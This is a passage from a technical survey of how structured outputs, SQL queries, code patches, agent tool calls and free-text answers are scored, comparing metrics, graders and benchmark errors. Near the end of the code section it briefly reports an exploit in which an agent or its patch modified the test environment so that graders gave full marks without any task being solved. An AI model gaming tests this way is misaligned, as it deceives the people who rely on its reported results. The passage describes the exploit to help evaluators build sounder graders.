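The algorithm always chooses the pairing that gives the model the highest score, which can hide mistakes. Suppose the model omits "toner, 2" and wrongly adds "staples, 2". These are two separate mistakes, but the algorithm will pair the items if neither has a better match, and the model gets credit for the quantity. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring the names to match before two items are paired. Zhang and colleagues don't require any such match.

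Long lists are also slow to pair, because the work grows roughly with the cube of the length. One document in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 26,725 rows. Their scorer first pairs identical rows, which doesn't change the score, and runs the algorithm only on the rest.

Barzelay and colleagues also pair table rows with the Hungarian algorithm, and caution that their matching doesn't penalise a value in the wrong field of the right row, such as a city entered as a state. A scorer can use the same algorithm and still catch this mistake by comparing fields by name after pairing the rows.

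Ferguson and colleagues instead use a language model to pair the items. It takes both lists and the rules for each field, and returns the matched pairs, the missed items and the invented ones. A model may match "A4 paper" with "copier paper" even when no field is identical. But part of the score then depends on another model's judgement, whereas Zhang and colleagues' scorer always gives the same result for the same output.

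### Missing fields, nulls and inventions

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between fields that hold a value, hold a null or are absent. They count an omission when the reference has a value and the response lacks the field, and an invention (their word is "hallucination") when the reference is null and the response has a value. A medical record that omits a penicillin allergy is dangerous in a different way from one that invents a diagnosis, so a single error rate is not enough to decide whether a model is safe to use.

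Zhang and colleagues treat an absent field as a null. This is convenient because a model that drops empty fields hasn't lost any information. They also give credit for every blank field that the model correctly leaves blank, so inventing a value lowers the score. As a result, an empty record scores 0.70 on a form with 100 fields, 70 of them blank, which is the same weakness that plain accuracy has in ontology matching. Reporting the filled and blank fields separately would solve this.

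Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, omitting or inventing a single field lowers precision and recall equally. Only missing or extra list items make the two differ, so a gap between them is a useful sign that a model has cut a list short. On documents of more than 50 pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had 83.7% precision and 26.5% recall. Most of what it returned was right, but it left out most of the rows. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had 94.0% precision and 78.6% recall on the same documents.

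Some benchmarks barely penalise invented content. In *SO-Bench*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested extraction from images such as screenshots, charts and scanned documents. They report a form of recall, the share of reference fields that the response matches, and acknowledge that a model could score well while adding many fields that aren't in the reference. If the third invoice rule reported recall instead of F1, the response would score 8/8 despite the staples.

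### One comparison for every field, or one for each

The main measure in the Structured Output Benchmark requires every value to match exactly. A second measure normalises both texts and gives partial credit by token F1, which measures their overlap in words. Singh and colleagues list responses that failed exact match and sort them into real errors and harmless differences. The last column shows token F1 scores for four of these, calculated with their formula and assuming that the scorer deletes punctuation without leaving a space, as SQuAD's script does.

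| Reference | Response | Real error? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISBN: 978-1-118-90210-3 | 978-1-118-90210-3 | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| December 1st | First of December | No | 0 | 0.40 |
| country music artist | American country music artist | Yes | 0 | 0.86 |
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | Yes | 0 | 0.57 |

Exact match gives all four the same score. Omitting "ISBN:" before a correct identifier lowers the score as much as adding the word "American" without support from the source. Token F1 gives them different scores but ranks them badly. The invented nationality scores highest of the four, and the wrong age range scores higher than the correct date.

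The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-5 scored 0.769 on exact values, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.796, but was slightly ahead on token overlap, by 0.859 to 0.856. Partial credit for GPT-5's more freely worded answers closed most of the gap, but the format check reversed the order. Invalid responses score zero on both measures, and Gemini produced more of them (2.8%, against 1.7% for GPT-5). Dividing by the pass rates gives the average among valid responses, where Gemini leads on token overlap too, by 0.881 to 0.874.

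Ferguson and colleagues write the comparison rules into the schema, where a note on each field specifies its own metric. An identifier must match exactly, an amount of money may differ by a small margin such as 0.1%, and a language model decides whether two company names or descriptions mean the same. People who know the subject can change these rules without editing any code.

Identifiers need their own rule. Ferguson and colleagues' fuzzy metric, meant for text with possible typing errors, accepts strings with an edit similarity of at least 0.8. "INV-204" and "INV-205" differ in one character out of seven, so their similarity is 0.86. An evaluator that applied this metric to invoice numbers would accept the wrong invoice.

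The July ExtractBench is stricter. Zhang and colleagues convert dates to a standard format and tidy spaces, then require an exact match, with no tolerance for numerical differences. They list exceptions for particular fields in advance, such as ignoring capitals on typewritten forms, and accept alternative readings where a document is ambiguous. The table compares the two benchmarks, which are easy to confuse.

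| | Ferguson and colleagues, February 2026 | Zhang and colleagues, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 35 | 370 |
| Document types | 5 | 67 |
| Pairing of list items | Language model | Hungarian algorithm |
| Comparison of fields | Metric named in the schema | Exact, with listed exceptions |
| Absent field | Distinct from null | Same as null |
| Main average | Over fields | Over documents |
| Best overall score | 6.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 95.6% (LlamaExtract Agentic Plus) |

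The scores of 6.9% and 95.6% on ExtractBench, reported five months apart, can't be compared to measure how much the technology improved, because the documents and nearly every scoring choice changed along with the systems. Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells the product that came first.

### Exact and fuzzy scores on the same outputs

SO-Bench shows how much partial leniency changes scores on the same documents. Its exact score requires identical values. Its fuzzy score also accepts near matches, measured by edit distance for text and relative error for numbers, but only in fields whose answer isn't printed in the image, such as a value the model has to read off a line chart. Feng, Ma and colleagues report both scores as percentages, for single fields and for whole records, where one wrong field makes the record wrong.

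| Model | Fields, exact | Fields, fuzzy | Whole record, exact | Whole record, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.46 | 73.14 | 11.38 | 18.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.93 | 66.32 | 6.74 | 11.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.32 | 62.67 | 5.15 | 8.74 |
| GPT-5 | 61.17 | 62.74 | 5.22 | 11.60 |

The fuzzy rule adds less than two points to any field score, but it more than doubles GPT-5's score on whole records. Many records must have failed the exact rule because of a single near match. Under the fuzzy rule, GPT-5 also moves slightly ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet on fields and overtakes Gemini 2.5 Flash on whole records.

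These differences are small, and larger reversals occur among weaker models. On the government forms in VAREX, MiniCPM-V4 got 67.9% of the values exactly right and Gemma 3 4B got 65.3%. When values received partial credit based on edit distance, Gemma led 75.0% to 69.8%. Barzelay and colleagues attribute the wide gap between Gemma's two scores to differences in formatting.

Even the fuzzy scores are probably too low. When Feng, Ma and colleagues looked into why so few whole records matched, they found that models had often given the right meaning in words too different for edit distance to match. They left out any comparison of meaning to keep the scoring simple and reproducible.

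### Combining the verdicts

After judging every field, the evaluator has to decide what to average over. In the February ExtractBench, the schema for company reports has 369 fields, while the other four have between 12 and 31. Company reports make up 7 of the 35 documents but 84% of all field verdicts, and no model produced valid output for any of them. The overall score of 4.6%, which averages over fields, therefore mostly reflects that one schema. Averaging the same verdicts by document gives 25.1%, which makes the six models look much better but leaves them in the same order.

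The Structured Output Benchmark has a similar imbalance between types of source. Its overall ranking weights records by number and by the complexity of their schemas, which gives text documents about 93% of the weight. Gemma-4-31B had the best accuracy on images but came fourteenth overall, so the overall ranking is a poor guide for choosing a model for scanned documents.

The score also depends on what counts as one field. The sports results in Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark consist largely of nested lists of athletes. A list counts as one field, so it can fail as a whole even if most of its values are right. Models produced valid output for the sports results in 90% of attempts but passed only 12.5% of the fields.

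The opposite extreme is to count only perfect records. This score falls quickly as records get longer. If a model gets each field right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes about 57% of records with 11 fields and 8% of those with 50. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual share is often higher. In VAREX, where the median form has 11 fields, GPT-4o got 94.8% of the values right and 64.3% of the forms perfect. A company that plans to check every record by hand may care more about the share of correct values, but one that wants to process forms without checking them needs the share of perfect forms.

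### When the parts form an expression

Flattening works when each value has a fixed place in a record. It works less well for logical statements, whose meaning depends on how the parts fit together. OAEI has a track for such cases, in which one concept corresponds to a combination of several others. For example, one ontology may have a concept "AcceptedPaper", while another has only "Paper", "hasDecision" and "Acceptance". The correct correspondence links the first concept to the expression

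$$\text{Paper} \sqcap \exists\,\text{hasDecision}.\text{Acceptance},$$

which describes a paper that has some decision that is an acceptance.

We can draw this expression as a tree with five nodes. "And" is at the top, with "Paper" and "some" below it, and "hasDecision" and "Acceptance" are below "some". *Tree edit distance* is the lowest total cost of inserting, deleting and relabelling nodes to turn one tree into another. *FOLBench* (2026), which evaluates open-ended responses by comparing their logical form with a reference, turns the distance into a similarity:

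$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit cost}}{\max(|V_c|, |V_g|)},$$

where $|V_c|$ and $|V_g|$ are the numbers of nodes in the response and the reference.

*Graph edit distance* applies the same idea to networks, in which a node can have any number of links, and its edits can also add or remove links. *An Overview of Distance and Similarity Functions for Structured Data* (2020) notes that computing it exactly is NP-complete, and so very slow in practice for large graphs. Some programs therefore approximate it with the Hungarian algorithm. Trees allow faster methods. For graphs, someone also has to decide in advance how much each kind of edit adds to the distance.

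The two measures can give conflicting results for the same response. The table compares three responses with the reference expression, and each edit counts as 1. The tree measure takes the order of branches into account, as the standard algorithm does. The graph measure ignores order and divides the number of edits by the total number of nodes and links in the reference, which is nine.

| Response | Same meaning? | Tree similarity | Graph similarity |
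|---|---|---|---|
| (some hasDecision Acceptance) and Paper | Yes | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Paper or (some hasDecision Acceptance) | No | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Paper and hasDecision | No | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The first response only swaps the two halves of the expression. An unordered graph stays the same, but the tree measure counts deleting "Paper" and inserting it again on the other side. For the third response, the tree measure counts two edits, inserting "some" and "Acceptance", while the graph measure counts at least five because it also includes the links. So either measure can give the higher score, depending on the mistake.

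The second response is a near miss. It replaces "and" with "or", which changes a single node, but the response now describes a much larger group that includes every rejected paper. The tree measure still ranks it above the first response, even though the first is correct.

### Two structural scores in the OAEI complex track

OAEI introduced both measures in its complex track in 2025. The table shows the F1 scores that Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report for some of the systems and tasks. CMT, Conference and EKAW are ontologies about organising conferences, and the other two tasks are about bodies of water.

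| Task | System | Graph edit distance | Tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT–Conference | Matcha | 0.431 | 0.000 |
| | CANARD | 0.352 | 0.277 |
| CMT–EKAW | Matcha | 0.404 | 0.000 |
| | CANARD | 0.300 | 0.297 |
| Hydro3–SWO | Matcha | 0.568 | 0.000 |
| | CMatch | 0.208 | 0.325 |
| HydrOntology (translated)–SWO | Matcha | 0.353 | 0.299 |
| | CMatch | 0.170 | 0.062 |

Matcha leads on all four tasks by graph edit distance but scores zero on three of them by tree edit distance. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues don't explain the gap. Differences in the order of branches or the weight given to links seem too small to account for it. They would lower a score, but a measure that gives partial credit should rarely give exactly 0.000 to a whole alignment that scores 0.431 on another measure.

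A more likely cause is that the tree scorer couldn't read most of the correspondences, or required some part of them to match before it gave any credit. Some indirect evidence for the first possibility comes from a separate test judged by hand. There, Matcha's complex correspondences combined classes directly with properties, like "Paper and hasDecision" in the earlier table, which the track's file format doesn't allow. A strict program might discard such expressions, while a looser one might turn them into graphs. This can't fully explain the scores, because two other systems, AMLC and CMatch, also scored 0.000 by tree edit distance on CMT–Conference, and Matcha got 0.299 on the translated HydrOntology task. It would be much easier to tell a bad alignment from an unreadable one if the organisers published how many correspondences each scorer could read.

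The hand-judged test is also a reason to be cautious about the higher score, because the judges found no correct complex correspondences in Matcha's output. That test used a different version of the conference data, so the outputs may not be the same. Still, an F1 of 0.431 by graph edit distance may mean that many of the correspondences contain some of the right parts, rather than that 43% of them are right.

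Both distances measure differences in how expressions are written, so they can be greater than zero even when two expressions are logically equivalent. For example, "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", but turning one into the other takes several edits. *FOLBench* therefore uses tree edit distance alongside a separate check of logical equivalence. The equivalence check can show whether a response is correct, and the edit distance can then show how far a wrong response is from the reference.

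## Comparing queries, code and tool calls by what they do

Programs, like logical expressions, can look different and mean the same thing. But a grader can also run programs, so it has three ways to compare them. It can compare their text, usually after normalising it. It can parse each program into a *syntax tree*, which records the program's parts and how they fit together, and compare the trees. Or it can run both programs and compare the results.

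### One query at three levels

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. In a *text-to-SQL* benchmark, a model gets a question in ordinary language and writes a query that should answer it. Suppose the question asks for the names of people in Rome aged 34 or over, and the reference query is

`SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34 AND city = 'Rome'`

The table shows four responses that differ from the reference only after WHERE. The first test database contains two people in Rome, Ana (40) and Ben (25). The second adds a third, Caro (34). The text comparison ignores spacing and the capitalization of SQL keywords, and the tree comparison also ignores the order of the conditions.

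| Response after WHERE | Same meaning? | Text | Tree | First database | Second database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `age>=34 and city='Rome'` | Yes | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| `city = 'Rome' AND age >= 34` | Yes | No | Match | Match | Match |
| `age > 33 AND city = 'Rome'` | Yes | No | No | Match | Match |
| `age > 34 AND city = 'Rome'` | No | No | No | Match | No |

If ages are whole numbers, "over 33" and "at least 34" describe the same people, so the third response returns the same result as the reference on every possible database. The fourth response returns only Ana from the first database, as the reference does, but it leaves out Caro in the second.

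Some methods fall between the levels. *OptiSQL* (2026) compares text but also sorts conditions joined by AND, so it would accept the second response. The Spider benchmark originally parsed each query and compared the sets of clauses. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020), Zhong, Yu and Klein examined 21 systems submitted to Spider and found that this method's false-rejection rate averaged 2.5% and was 8.1% at worst.

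Write $q(w)$ for the result of running query $q$ on database $w$. A response $q$ is equivalent to the reference $g$ if

$$q(w) = g(w) \quad \text{for every possible database } w.$$

No program can decide for every pair of queries whether they are equivalent, meaning that they return the same results on every database, so graders run them on a finite set of test databases instead. Queries with identical text are equivalent, but equivalent queries can also differ in text, so text comparison gives a lower bound on how many responses mean the same as the reference. Running the queries gives an upper bound, because equivalent queries always agree on the test databases, but queries that agree there may differ on others. Adding a normalisation step can only add matches to the text comparison, whereas adding a test database can only remove matches found by running the queries.

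### Finding a database that separates two queries

*Execution accuracy* is the share of responses that return the same result as the reference on the benchmark's database. Measuring it requires a rule for when two results match. BIRD, one of the most widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks, compares results as sets of rows, so it ignores duplicates and row order but counts a result with an extra column as wrong. *SQLMorph* (2026) criticizes this for giving a result with a harmless extra column the same score as a completely wrong one, and proposes measuring precision and recall over the cells of the result instead. If the reference returns ten names and the response returns the same names with their ages, recall is 1 and precision is 0.5.

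The more serious problem is accidental agreement, as with the fourth response on the first database. Zhong and colleagues look for databases that expose it:

1. Make near misses of the reference query by changing one thing at a time, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, changing 34 to 33 or dropping a condition. They made 94 per query on average.
2. Generate random databases that include the constants from the query and values close to them, such as 34 and 35.
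3. Keep a database only if it separates the reference from a near miss that the databases kept so far do not.

Testing on a single database failed to distinguish 5% of the near misses from their references. With 1,000 random databases, less than 1% were still indistinguishable, and some of those turned out to mean the same as the reference.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), a more recent method, searches for a separating database directly. It translates both queries into logical constraints and uses a solver to look for table contents on which the results differ. For `age >= 34` and `age > 34`, one row is enough. The solver treats the age as an unknown $x$ and finds that $x = 34$ satisfies only the first condition. The search was limited to five rows per table, so a failed search doesn't prove that two queries are equivalent. When the solver did find a separating database,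 it took less than four seconds on average.

They applied this to the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had written for BIRD, and also tested each separating database on the other systems' queries. The systems' accuracy fell by between 10.2 and 14.3 percentage points. CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL fell from 71.3% on the official database to 57.8%, and from first place to fourth.

### When the reference query is wrong

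These lower scores are not necessarily more accurate, because a response that differs from the reference may be the correct one. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the leader's queries that their method had found to differ from the reference. The response was wrong in 26% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference was wrong in most of the rest.

One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query is meant to exclude the two normal readings, "-" and "+-", but its condition is `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the second half, a bare string, as false, so the query excludes only "-" and can return a healthy patient. On BIRD's database it happens to return the same birthday as a correct query, so the official test doesn't detect the mistake. The stricter comparison does find a difference, but counts it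 as the model's error.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Two SQL experts judged two models' answers to questions from a version of Spider, without knowing how the automatic graders had scored them. The experts called 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that matched the reference on several databases wrong, and only 36.8% and 36.3% of those that failed to match. Almost two thirds of the rejected answers were acceptable, or at least not clearly wrong. An AI review attributed most of these rejections to vague questions, unrealistic test databases and suspected errors in the references.

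Errors are common in other text-to-SQL benchmarks too. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, report mistakes in the question, the reference query or the background information for 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD. They report such mistakes in 76 of the 121 examples with public references (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider.

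They then took 100 BIRD questions, corrected 48 of them and tested 16 systems on both versions. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Across all 16, the rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. With 100 questions, each one is worth a percentage point, so a few corrections can reorder systems with similar scores, but a gain of 19 points is too large to explain this way.

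Jin and colleagues also had to change the data for six of the questions. One asked for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, and the database stored lap times as text. Sorting them alphabetically gives the right order as long as every time has a single digit for the minutes. The researchers added a lap of "11:00.365", which sorts before "2:00.000", so a query that sorts the times as text now returns the wrong driver.

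Current scores are hard to interpret without such corrections. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports an execution accuracy of 80.04% on BIRD for Google's system and about 72.8% for GPT-5.5. Klopfenstein and colleagues estimated that faulty references might keep even a perfect system from scoring much above 80% on BIRD's development set. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model scored 93.0% and 94.2% on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. The usual figure for human experts is 92.96%, though it comes from a different set of BIRD questions. Part of the model's gain came from a stricter reward in training. Zhu, Choi and colleagues found that comparing results alone had an average false-positive rate of 32.8%.

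### Extending the tests for code

Benchmarks for general programming usually run a response on a set of tests, each with an input and an expected output. HumanEval and MBPP, two early benchmarks of short Python problems, had few tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended HumanEval's tests with new inputs generated by language models and small random changes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extended set had 80 times as many tests and lowered *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes, by up to 19.3–28.9%. They also report that MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of such programs were really wrong, so the stricter tests also rejected some correct programs, as happened with SQL.

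Newer benchmarks use whole software projects. In SWE-bench, a model reads a report of a bug or missing feature and changes the project's code, and the grader runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a fix to the web framework Django for which the developers' tests check the output of `escape()` but not `urlize()`, another function that the fix affects. A patch that leaves out the necessary change to `urlize()` still passes every test.

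*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to the SWE-bench tasks where it had found the existing tests weak. The added tests rejected 170 of 599 previously accepted patches (28.4%) in the Lite version and 92 of 584 (15.7%) in the Verified version. These rates cover only the tasks with weak tests, so the rates over all tasks would be lower.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent check on DeepSWE, whose tests were written by hand to accept any working solution. They removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of the incomplete patches still got full marks. Some of the missing blocks may not have been essential, so this could overstate how often the tests accept faulty patches. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they made 133 damaged or shortened versions of the reference solutions, and the official tests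 accepted 44. They checked these 44 by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement of the task.

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task never mentions this name, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails before the tests start. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of those reviewed, mostly tests that demanded unstated details or features. Because OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 often failed, the review was more likely to find overly strict tests than weak ones.

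OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and some because they let incomplete fixes pass. Yet the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. Even if they solved every sound task, they must also have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. They may have passed those because the tests were weak, because they made lucky guesses about hidden requirements, or because they had memorized the original fix.

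### Tool calls and final states

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that changes a flight booking. A grader can compare the agent's calls and their arguments with reference calls, or run the agent's calls on a copy of the database and compare the final state with the one the reference calls produce.

Suppose a customer wants to move booking B17 to 3 May 2026, and the airline's policy requires the agent to ask for confirmation first. The reference is a single call, `change_flight("B17", "2026-05-03")`. The table compares the strictest form of call matching, which allows no extra calls, with a check of the final database.

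| What the agent does | Correct? | Matching calls | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking, asks for confirmation and makes the reference call | Yes | Reject | Accept |
| Asks for confirmation and writes the date as "3 May 2026", which the tool also understands | Yes | Reject | Accept |
| Makes the reference call without asking | No | Accept | Accept |
| Makes no call but tells the customer that the flight has changed | No | Reject | Reject |

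Normalising the arguments and ignoring calls that only read data would fix the first two rows. The third requires checking the conversation, because the database doesn't record requests for confirmation.

According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the customer-service benchmark τ-bench compares the final database with a target state. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), has separate checks for the database, the required actions and what the agent told the user. Each task specifies which checks count.

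Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the official grader on 146 of the successor's airline and banking tasks. They made near misses by removing a step from the reference or changing one argument slightly, and correct variants by adding harmless calls. The grader accepted all the correct variants, and on 89 tasks it also rejected every near miss. On 33 others it accepted at least one near miss and caught only 53% of them on average. The remaining 24 had a reference that didn't change the database, as might happen when the agent should refuse a request. An agent that did nothing passed the database check on all 24, and on 23 of them it got full marks because no other check counted towards the score.

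This test could not detect valid solutions that end in a different state, because all its correct variants ended in the reference state. If a policy allows two outcomes and the benchmark stores only one, an agent that chooses the other fails despite following the policy. *τ³-bench*, the next version, corrected such cases. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), its developers changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including some whose reference actions were not the only correct ones.

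The correction changed the customers' instructions and the reference actions but left the ambiguous policies unchanged. Of two tasks that depend on the same clause, one now lets the agent use a workaround and the other requires it to refuse. The customers' instructions make the right action clear in each task, but anyone who writes a new task with that clause will face the same ambiguity.

### When to run a response and what running misses

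Running a program is better than comparing its text when a task has many correct solutions and the grader can observe everything that matters about the outcome. Text comparison is useful as a first step, because a program identical to a correct reference needs no further check. It may also be the only option when running the program would be too dangerous or expensive. If the task is about the code itself, such as rewriting a function without a loop, the grader can learn more from the syntax tree than from the output.

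A program that passes its tests may still fail on untested inputs, run far too slowly or contain a security hole. Checking only the final state can also miss what an agent did on the way, such as reading private records or deleting a file and restoring it. A grader that checks only a summary of the final state can miss mistakes in the state itself. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found a data-processing task whose grader compares five totals and gives full marks even if the program assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

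Adding tests helps only if they are correct. Language models can write tests with little effort, but Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair a benchmark were defective and rejected the reference solution. *SWE-ABS* (2026) therefore tries to keep its added tests from depending on details of the reference patch. Evaluators should run every new test on the reference and, if possible, on a correct solution written in a different way. They should also submit a few near misses and an empty response, which would have exposed the tasks that reward an agent for doing nothing.

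The agent also has to be unable to tamper with the tests or their output. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify, and relied on the output.

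## Asking a language model whether two answers match

A grader can't run or parse most answers in ordinary language as it can a program or a formula, so evaluators often use another language model to grade them. They can ask the model whether the response is correct, or give it the reference answer and ask whether the response means the same. Researchers often call both methods "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), although they differ greatly in reliability. Here, *judging* means grading without a reference and *matching* means grading with one.

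### Why matching is usually easier

One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The gas gains about 2.88 joules per kelvin and its surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is 0. Chandak and colleagues report that Google's Gemma 3 27B left out the surroundings and answered 2.89. A matcher can reject this answer by comparing it with the reference answer, 0, but a judge has to find the mistake, and a model that would make the same mistake will probably accept the answer.

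Judging an answer can be about as hard as producing one. If a question has only one correct answer, a model that can always produce it can also judge any response by comparing that response with its own answer. When Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro and MATH, the models recognised correct answers about as often as they produced them, and the smaller ones were worse at recognising them.

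Proofs are an exception, as are questions that accept any graph containing a cycle. Two correct proofs of a theorem may have little in common, so it makes more sense to check a proof directly than to compare it with a reference proof.

### What to put in the prompt

A matching prompt needs five parts, shown here with a made-up example.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How long is a marathon? |
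| Reference answer | 42.195 km |
| Response | About 26.2 miles |
| Match rule | Accept other units and errors of up to 1%. Reject a response that omits part of the reference or offers several answers without choosing one. |
| Verdict | Output 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. |

The prompt that Chandak and colleagues used has all five. It also limits the grader to checking whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct. Its match rule is much the same as the one their annotators followed. It applies the 1% limit for numbers to the difference between the two answers divided by their mean. Taken literally, this accepts −50 for a reference of −5, because the negative mean makes the result negative and therefore below the limit. A language model will probably apply the rule as intended, but specifying absolute values would be safer.

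Some prompts leave out the question. The grading prompt for *FrontierScience-Olympiad*, a science benchmark, contains only the reference, the response and a match rule, according to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026). This is usually enough for a chemical formula, but a grader would need the question to justify accepting "secondary school" when the reference is "secondary school teachers". The prompt also accepts numbers that agree after rounding to one decimal place, such as 6.69 and 6.7. This is too loose for small numbers, since 0.04 and 0.01 both round to 0.0.

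If a question has several correct answers, the prompt can list them and accept a match with any one. Feng and colleagues add a note with facts from Wikipedia, so that the grader can also accept a correct answer missing from the list. The grader then has to judge whether that answer is correct, using the note as evidence, instead of matching it to a listed one. Their prompt also has the grader decide whether the response commits to one answer, offers several without choosing, or gives none. A response that expresses doubt and then answers counts as committed.

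### Measuring agreement with Scott's pi

To compare graders, Chandak and colleagues measured how well each one agreed with trusted verdicts. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when most responses are correct, because a grader that accepts everything will then agree most of the time. They used *Scott's pi*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2.$$

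Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $m$ is the average of $p$, the share of responses that are correct according to the trusted verdicts, and $q$, the share that the grader accepts. The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

On Feng and colleagues' 141 labelled answers, F1 couldn't distinguish containment from a grader that accepts every answer, but pi is 0.60 for containment and −0.10 for that grader.

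Cohen's kappa uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, which is smaller than pi's estimate by $(p-q)^2/2$. Pi is therefore lower than kappa whenever a grader accepts more or fewer responses than it should, and the gap grows with the difference between $p$ and $q$. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi for this reason.

### Matching against judging and multiple choice

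Their first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B's responses to the hardest level of MATH and took verdicts from the rule-based checker Math-Verify as the standard. They also tested three multiple-choice formats.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, picking the option the model finds most likely as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, each option assessed separately | 0.43 |
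| Judging by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.72 |
| Matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

A model about 400 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3 graded much better with a reference answer than DeepSeek-V3 did without one. The third row also shows that a plausible average can be misleading. Assessing each option separately put Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions it had got right.

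The 0.97 figure measures agreement with Math-Verify, which rejects some correct answers, so the matcher may have been right in some of the disagreements. Rules already work fairly well on MATH, so the more important test is on answers written in words.

For that test, Chandak and colleagues used their annotators' verdicts on four models' responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, about 800 for each benchmark. They counted only the questions that had passed their filter, so the results don't cover questions with several different correct answers. The larger matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Judges did worse, and more than 80% of the errors that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made as judges came from accepting wrong answers, which would make the tested models look better than they are.

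Chandak and colleagues then ranked 17 models by multiple choice and by matching. GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings when they had to write their own answers, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. This comparison changes the task as well as the grader. Multiple choice rewards models for spotting differences between the options. A small model trained on MMLU-Pro's options without the questions chose correctly 41% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Using a different matcher on the same responses did not significantly change the rankings.

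Matching also cost no more than multiple choice overall. The models wrote longer responses when they saw options, and the extra text usually cost more than running the matcher.

### A test with a current model

The judges in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger model might know enough to grade without a reference. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5. It used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median of a measurement is across many studies, with reference answers calculated from 45,441 experimental records. Six question-answering systems gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. The graders saw either the reference and its tolerance, the passages and database results that the system had retrieved, or only the question and answer.

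| Grader | Information given | Cohen's kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |

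The reference still makes a very large difference, but these questions are unusually hard to judge. The graders received at most eight passages, which isn't enough for anyone to check a median over hundreds of papers. The difference would probably be smaller for questions that Claude Opus 5.5 can answer from memory.

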